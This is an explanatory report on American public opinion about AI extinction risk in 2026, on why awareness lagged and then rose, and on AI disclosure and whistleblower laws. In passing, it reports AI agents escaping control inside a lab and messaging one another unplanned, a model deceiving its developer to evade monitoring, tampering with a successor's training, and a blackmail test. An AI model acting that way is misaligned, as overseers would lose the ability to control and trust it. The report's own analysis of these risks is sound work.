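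People can also worry more while knowing less. A nervous airline passenger may grip the armrest whenever the plane shakes, while the pilot knows the shaking is harmless. But the pilot also knows that one of the fuel gauges has failed, and the passenger doesn't. The passenger worries more than the pilot overall but knows less about aircraft, and isn't worried about the gauge at all.

McClain and colleagues found that the public was more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on jobs in general, but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 62% of experts. Some drivers have since come to agree with the experts. Ron Theusch, who drives a truck in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate at all hours.

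The public may be more pessimistic about extinction than most researchers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, which few people would call likely, but 27% of American voters called extinction likely in June 2026. An accurate briefing should make many of those voters less afraid if the median researcher is right. Safety specialists gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and if they are right, an accurate briefing should frighten many of the other voters.

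### What people know about AI

Hardly any of these polls test knowledge, so they cannot show directly who knows less. People's own reports suggest that awareness has grown greatly. The share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, and 96% have heard at least a little. Pew also asked which technology first came to mind. About three in ten people named chatbots, and about 8% thought of robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

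But people can easily say they have heard of something, which makes awareness hard to measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same people twice, about four months apart, how much they had heard about AI. The correlation between their two answers was only 0.56. Some people had presumably heard more in the meantime, but the overall level barely changed, so much of the variation probably came from people describing the same experience differently.

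Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* did test knowledge, in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, respondents scored 48% on average. Among people who use AI every day, 82% claimed to understand the basics, but the group's average score was only 49%. Co-author Katherine Ognyanova concluded that using AI raises confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

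A person who guessed every answer would expect to get half of them right. If respondents could also say they didn't know, a score of 48% is better than it looks, because it would include some questions they chose not to guess. In either case, the result is a reason for caution about polls that rely on people's own opinion of their knowledge. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. The Rutgers test suggests that some of those people did not know a great deal, so the difference may not mean that learning about AI makes people more afraid of it.

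Experience in the tech industry makes little difference to whether people fear human extinction. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in tech were concerned, compared with 41% of all Americans. But only about 6% of those who had worked in tech had no clear view, compared with 14% of the public.

None of this measures whether people understand how AI could cause a disaster. The Rutgers statements were about AI in general, and a person could get all 12 right without having heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the experts in Field's survey hadn't heard of it either. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers could ask both to explain in a few sentences how a system could escape its developers' control, and have someone mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The public would almost certainly do worse on average, though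 perhaps by less than researchers expect.

### Before and after September 2026

Coxon's post spread widely, but polls that repeat an earlier question mostly show no jump in opinion after it. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share had reached 55% by March 2026. At the end of September, after three weeks of warnings about extinction, it was 53%. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen well before the posts, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

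Polls on the pace of AI development give no sign of a surge in concern, but they can't establish that opinion stood still. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the Associated Press poll found 64% in October. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas the three answers in the October poll (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 99%. Among Pew's respondents who took a view, 75% said too quickly. A third poll, reported by YouGov (2026), had already found 71% saying too fast in May.

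However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, describes a rapid increase in concern. The posts may also have changed what people worry about without changing how many are worried. Quinnipiac's harm question is about day-to-day life, so a person who decides that AI might kill everyone in 2035 has no reason to change her answer. The obvious figure to compare is the 73% concerned about human survival, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for it.

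Unprompted awareness is the measure most likely to have changed, and the Observatory last measured it before Coxon resigned. The ten-point rise in unprompted awareness shows that many people had begun to think of AI as an extinction risk before the most famous warning appeared.

Between the spring and early summer of 2026, the share of Americans in Annenberg's survey who opposed a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years did not change significantly, at 42% and then 39%. Rutgers found that the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% by August 2026.

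### A gap between the parties

Fear of AI has become more partisan, as some cautious campaigners expected. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

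Republicans are now more likely than Democrats to trust AI, a reversal since late 2024. At that time, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The overall figure stayed at about 46%, so the national average doesn't show the change.

But the parties still mostly agree about what to do. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and in YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. So far they disagree much more about how frightening AI is than about whether to restrain it. A senator seeking votes from both parties for a safety bill might do better to talk about regulation than about extinction.

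### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls surveyed Americans, and there is much less evidence from other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the warnings of September 2026.

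People in a country with few doctors may be less concerned about AI because they know the risks but think an AI that can diagnose malaria is worth taking them for, or because they have heard little about AI. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is also about AI in daily life, so the answers don't show how many people have heard that AI might cause extinction.

In lower-income countries, the first difficulty is finding people to ask. An online panel in Nairobi would reach students and office workers, many of them fluent in English, but miss the Kenyan farmer. The Observatory's question would suit her because it needs no technical vocabulary and does not suggest the answer, but someone would have to visit her and ask it in her language. Without such interviews, polls can show that many Americans fear AI, but not whether most of the people at risk have heard the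 warning.

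## Why awareness lagged, and why it jumped in 2026

By 2023 about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but only about one in eight named it as a likely cause of human extinction. The idea that AI might kill everyone, and that some of its own developers thought so, spread more slowly than general unease about AI. Several causes probably held it back, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

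### Researchers who kept quiet

For years most AI researchers did not fear that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no such fear to hide from the public. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 magazine comment, the AI researcher David Krueger attributes this to the field's history. By 2012 several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

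Krueger heard the arguments for extinction risk early on, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their main reasons were cultural and historical. If other newcomers made the same assumption, each would have taken the others' lack of worry as evidence, and the field could have stayed unworried without anyone checking the arguments. This is only one person's account, but it fits Field's finding that most AI professionals had, at best, only heard of instrumental convergence.

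Other researchers were worried but spoke carefully. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of sounding sensible in the press while voicing fear in private. After his colleagues agreed with him, the news site Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken out within 72 hours, and asked, "what took you all so long?" One of them, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, had wondered whether his post would get him into more trouble. The July petition is better evidence of how common such fears were, because nearly a quarter of its first-day signers withheld their names even though it did not ask any company to slow down. Confidentiality agreements may have silenced others.

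Still, much of what shocked people in September was already public. Hinton and Amodei had both given probabilities of disaster, and Axios wrote that Amodei and many others had given its reporters similar warnings for years. But *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observed that chief executives who had claimed to be building superintelligence had recently gone quiet about it, though their research had changed little.

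Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks caution makes people less likely to listen. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, posted in June 2025, he argues that listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious than when she seems ashamed of her belief. He describes a dinner where he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark the guests made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

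Soares also thinks that a mild proposal makes a grave warning sound insincere. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters believed everyone might die, a listener could wonder why they were asking only for reports. Politicians such as Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation as a gift to China, which Soares took as a sign that they had never understood the bill to be about extinction. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

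He offers the reception of his book as better evidence. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and Soares was trying to sell the book. His friend also pointed out that blunt talk might work in 2025 but might have failed in 2023. Cruz's reaction in September 2026 is stronger evidence for Soares's view, because Coxon had been very blunt and Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". But by then Cruz had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

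### A cleverer search engine

Most people's experience of AI gives them little reason to fear it. Axios' imagined manager uses it as "a more clever Google search" and sometimes finds it unimpressive. Lab staff work with stronger models that the public has not seen. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. OpenAI's staff and customers could give different but honest accounts of AI because they would be describing different systems.

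Everyday use may also have made the technology seem tame. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes how talk of extinction faded after 2023, as people started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. But in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of respondents who named AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, so the idea was spreading even while it got less attention.

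Nobody seems to have compared the fears of people who have used unreleased models with those of similar people who have not. Using these models also cannot be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky was already warning about extinction in 2008, relying on an argument when there was no impressive model to use. Access to new models explains the growing alarm inside the labs in 2026 better than it explains why so few outsiders had heard the argument before.

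### Growth that is hard to picture

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that this bias makes warnings about self-improving AI feel unrealistic. They cite experiments that found the bias to be widespread, even among highly educated people who know about it.

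Suppose AI can do a job that takes a person one hour, and the length of job it can manage doubles every six months. After six months it can do a two-hour job. Someone who assumes linear growth sees that AI has gained an hour and expects the same gain every six months.

| Time from start | True value | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
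| 1 year | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 18 months | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 30 months | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After three years there have been six doublings, so the true value is 2⁶ = 64 hours, or eight working days. The straight-line guess is 1 + 6 = 7 hours, less than one working day. After the first year the guess is only an hour too low, so the guesser has little warning of how large the error will become. Half of the final value is added in the last six months.

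Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

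| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
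| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still missed the first two by a wide margin. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by the end of 2027. One of his explanations is close to exponential growth bias. He had not fully appreciated that when a trend multiplies steadily, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His other explanation is uncertainty rather than bias. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the two trends, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

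Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for 2025 were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the result on another test by 20 percentage points. On one question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, whereas experts said 2030 and the public 2033. But Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that all three dates were too late.

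The typical AI researcher's forecast for the maths problem was decades off, which weakens the idea that experts knew what was coming and the public did not. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so people who judged AI by its effect on the economy had little to notice. Someone who had predicted every result in the table could still have expected AI to be harmless, because fast progress does not prove danger.

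Waiting for clear evidence is a sensible habit with most technologies, as the earlier waves of AI hype showed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* compares the months after ChatGPT's release to a beach where the sea has drawn back and most people keep sunbathing. The comparison assumes a tsunami was coming, which is the point in dispute, but it shows why people who wait for proof and people who follow a trend can see the same evidence and disagree about whether to act.

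### Death, films and jargon

People also tend to avoid thinking about their own deaths. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their existing views and play down the threat. They think a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley Park summit.

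Low search figures are weak evidence that people avoid the subject. They may not have heard the warning, or may have heard it on the news and felt no need to look it up. Coxon's post about everyone dying also reached a huge audience despite people's fear of death, although we can't tell from the view count how many readers then dismissed it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such messages persuade people.

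People have never seen an AI takeover, and this lack of a familiar example seems to be a bigger obstacle to awareness than fear of death. If fear of death were the main obstacle, people should also avoid talking about nuclear war, but it is one of the first dangers they think of. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is because people have seen what a nuclear bomb does. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved an audience that knew about Hiroshima, and many of them also remembered bombed cities.

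Most of the examples people have are films. *The Terminator* helps them imagine AI escaping human control, but it also makes the subject seem like entertainment. Krueger recalls that in the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. AI's association with science fiction may have weakened since, because only about 8% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that robots or science fiction came to mind first when they thought of AI.

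The researchers' vocabulary probably did not help public awareness. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, researchers have talked about p(doom) since around 2010. The term is slightly jokey and covers so many outcomes that some insiders avoid it. *Varieties of doom* describes a decision to politely refuse to give any p(doom) in public, because "doom" has seven layers that differ morally. The outermost is a sense that social life is ending because people prefer machines to one another. An outsider who asked an expert for the odds could therefore get a number with an unclear meaning, or no number. Nobody has shown that plainer words would have spread the idea sooner, but people could understand Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which said "kill all humans", without having any terms explained.

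### A warning from the seller

AI companies have trouble being believed whatever they say. Many people doubt that today's AI will transform their lives because they see little sign of it in their own experience. When companies say that future AI will be vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why they are racing to build it. Axios noted that critics hear such warnings as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

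Some of the companies' evidence invites suspicion. A member of Anthropic's alignment science team, quoted in Willison (2026), said an exercise about AI blackmail was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before. This is a reasonable way to explain an abstract danger, but an advertiser might describe a campaign in similar terms.

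In August 2026 Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main reason the public viewed AI negatively, and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) records. He thought ordinary people had distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades and always suspected a new scheme to cheat them. Amodei has an interest in this view, because if the warnings were the main reason, he would be partly to blame. But Quinnipiac's polling found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which supports part of his explanation.

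Distrust makes people doubt that the companies mean what they say, but it can also make them more afraid of AI. A person who thinks Anthropic would do anything for money has more reason to doubt its warnings, but also to fear its products. This may be one reason Americans could be so worried about AI and still be astonished that its developers were worried too.

Goedecke has a good reply to people who took Coxon's claim for a publicity stunt. He points out that people in this community have been writing about exactly what they fear, and why, for around two decades, starting long before they had shares in an AI company to promote. He concludes that they have earned the right to be treated as sincere. But he also writes that the danger itself seems "too silly to credit", although he knows the arguments well. People could therefore accept that the warnings are honest and still doubt that they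 are right.

### Why September and not February

Mrinank Sharma's resignation post drew about a million views in February 2026, and Coxon's drew more than a hundred million in September. Fear of death and difficulty picturing exponential growth can help to explain why awareness rose slowly, but they don't explain the difference between the two posts, because neither lessened in the months between.

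One explanation is that other events had made people more receptive to warnings. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches that went out on damp ground. He attributes the change in 2026 to the attack on Hugging Face and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The news from OpenAI also kept getting worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, and that outsiders learned in August that events had been much worse than its first announcements implied.

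Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, so his warning had to persuade people on its merits alone. Three separate trackers found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed the industry but moved to restrict it over the summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen sharply by March.

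This explanation fits the timing and the Observatory's finding that unprompted awareness had reached 34% before Coxon resigned. The link between the two kinds of worry is less certain. Someone angry about their electricity bill does not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, though they may be readier to believe the worst of the companies that raised it. Also, the lab employees' July petition, published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, drew much less attention than Coxon did.

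### The colleagues who agreed

The blogger paddo thinks the replies made the difference (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Colleagues had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Five days later Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Stanciuc stresses that Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for the work he was describing, whereas a resignation can look like a personal grievance. Fortune thought Coxon showed he meant what he said by giving up his Anthropic shares, and credited his post with giving other researchers an opening to say they were uncomfortable.

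The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", paddo reports. In a preference cascade, people who have been hiding the same opinion discover that others share it, and each one who speaks makes it safer for the next. For example, suppose four researchers in one building are worried. Ana will speak whatever happens, Bo will speak once one colleague has, Chen needs two and Dee needs three. Normally, all four speak. But if Bo is on holiday that week, only Ana speaks, and she seems to be the only one who is worried. So Sharma could have had as many worried colleagues as Coxon.

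This account explains well why so many insiders suddenly spoke up. It is less clear that they drew the audience, because some of the colleagues may have replied only after seeing how fast the post was spreading. The count passed 100 million overnight, so the order of events within a few hours matters.

Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive story 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to amplify it. Both writers consider this normal practice, and it cannot explain much of the thread's reach, because many people arrange publicity but very few get a hundred million views.

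### When repetition sounds like proof

Lichtenberg raises a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others, who find it more plausible in turn. This relies on people judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

Marta, the school secretary, might see Coxon's claim in a cousin's post, on the evening news and in a statement by her senator. They would feel like three separate reasons to believe it, although all three go back to one thread. If she shares the claim, her friends will seem to have one more. In an information cascade, which is a related process, people sensibly put aside their own judgement because so many others seem to have reached a conclusion, not knowing that most of them were copying too. A trivial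 event, such as an algorithm happening to promote a post, can start either kind of cascade.

The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a blog post from that week, describes how a group of computer science students walked into a packed computer lab and falsely announced that a virus was spreading. Other students ejected their disks, pulled out cables, screamed and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not contain the panic.

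The students might have behaved the same way if the virus had been real. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so neither the size of Coxon's audience nor the description of the reaction as a cascade is evidence about whether he was right. People who repeat a claim add evidence only if they have their own reasons for believing it. Hubinger had worked on alignment for years and was not relying on Coxon's thread, but most people who shared it had nothing to add. Even the agreement of several Anthropic researchers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they work together and have probably influenced one another.

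### Telling the explanations apart

The three accounts are compatible. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade starts more easily in an audience that is already primed, and confirmation by insiders gives people more to repeat. Comparing Coxon's post with earlier warnings gives some idea of what each factor contributed. The comparison needs to include how plain each warning was about extinction, though paddo thinks this was unimportant.

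| Warning | After the summer 2026 incidents? | Spoke plainly of extinction? | Backed by serving lab staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | No | No | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | A week after OpenAI's disclosure | No | Yes |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

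Only Coxon's warning had all three features. The 2023 statement had blunt wording and famous insiders but came before the incidents, and the July petition had over a thousand insiders but did not mention anyone dying. This suggests that paddo is wrong about the wording and that Soares was at least partly right. But there are only five cases, the 2023 statement got governments' attention, and luck could explain why one post reached a hundred million views instead of ten million.

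X could provide better evidence by publishing hour-by-hour view counts. If the count rose much faster after Hubinger's reply, his confirmation probably mattered. If the post already had tens of millions of views by then, the confirmation probably did not start the surge. X could also show how many views came from its recommendation algorithm and how many from people sharing the post.

Polls could test the other two accounts. If earlier events had prepared the audience, people who had followed the Hugging Face attack or opposed a local data centre before September should have reacted more strongly to Coxon than otherwise similar people. If repetition was the main cause, belief should depend more on how often people heard the claim than on who made it, and it should fade once the claim drops out of the news. The next resignation from a frontier lab will also be a test, because a prepared audience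 should notice a similar warning again, whereas if the first post spread mainly by luck, there is no reason to expect the next one to spread.

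## What developers must disclose and what stays hidden

Lab staff work with models that nobody outside has used, so their fears are based partly on evidence the public cannot see. Disclosure laws now require companies to publish some of it. The rest becomes public only if employees speak out or companies give outside evaluators access.

### The neighbours of chemical plants

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Many of the plant's neighbours did not know what it stored. The following August, a smaller leak occurred at a West Virginia plant run by the same American group, Union Carbide. Congress then passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

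Under the Act, plants that store hazardous chemicals must tell state and local emergency planners and the fire department what they hold, and residents can ask to see the records. Many factories must also report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes these figures, factory by factory, in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Publication seems to have changed how companies behaved. James T. Hamilton of Duke University found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. But factories reported their own figures, and other pollution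 laws and new ways of counting probably explain some of the decline.

The Act also limits what a company can hide as a trade secret. The company may withhold a chemical's exact name, but it must still give the general class, and a doctor treating someone in an emergency can demand the name. The risk of losing control of an AI system is harder to report because it has no unit of measurement, whereas anyone can compare two factories that both report in pounds.

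### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

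New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York gives developers much less time than California to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register with New York through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

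| What the developer produces | Who receives it | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year | Same framework as California |
| Report on a new model | The public | By the model's release | Same report as California |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | 24 hours |
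| Summary of risks from a large developer's internal use of models | State officials | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months |

The public therefore gets the plans and release documents but not the incident reports. Both states exempt those reports and the internal-use summaries from their public records laws, as PolicyRisk confirms for New York. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) highlights this secrecy. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents each year. A reader might learn that there had been four incidents but not which companies had them.

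Even when incident reports are confidential, officials who receive them within 72 hours can warn a hospital or call in the police. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share the reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. But residents who never hear about a danger cannot object to it or tell whether officials acted on it.

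Even the public documents are easy to miss, as Harvard's notice in the classified pages was. Marta, the school secretary in Ohio, and a Kenyan farmer with an internet connection can both read Anthropic's framework, but someone has to tell them it exists.

California limits fines to $1 million per violation and applies them only to large developers. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $1 million about every five minutes. The fines may matter less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state.

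SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. This is relevant to Coxon's complaint that senior people sound calmer in public than in private. A company could be breaking the law if it called a risk negligible when it had itself assessed that risk as serious, but it could legally avoid the subject in interviews as long as it published the required documents.

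### What counts as an incident

In California, most kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported harm on that scale.

One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI by escaping and sending one another unplanned messages. The law is meant to reveal such incidents, but it might therefore not cover this one, which alarmed much of Washington.

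### Before a model is released

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it makes a new model available to others, but not when only its own staff use the model. The company must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict the summary to officials who need to know.

This leaves a gap where the evidence is most alarming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Outsiders who study only released models could therefore get the trend wrong.

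Testing a model just before release is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, before any customer uses it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain work from earlier access, but the order of events supports its argument.

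### Audits in Illinois, regulators in Europe

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits address a weakness in the other two laws. Under SB 53, a company sets its own danger thresholds and is liable if it breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. The state also relies mostly on the company to report whether it kept its promises.

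According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would also have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Large developers must only explain how they use outside assessors and state how far those assessors were involved.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training and to keep technical documentation ready for regulators. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.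 But the most sensitive information again goes to officials, so the public learns more about a model's training data than about serious incidents involving it.

### Staff who want to speak

Employees can tell the public things that developers are not required to disclose. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to agree never to criticise it, with the threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed in June. Eleven of its 13 signers had worked at OpenAI. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

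The letter argued that companies knew a great deal about their systems' risks but had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly fixes this by protecting certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

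| What the letter asked of companies | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements or retaliation to prevent criticism over risk | No contracts or retaliation to prevent safety staff from reporting to officials or responsible managers |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | An anonymous internal process at large developers, with reports to directors each quarter |
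| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, while protecting trade secrets | No equivalent |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other routes fail | No equivalent |

Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified, and a post on X would not have been a protected report either way. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations.

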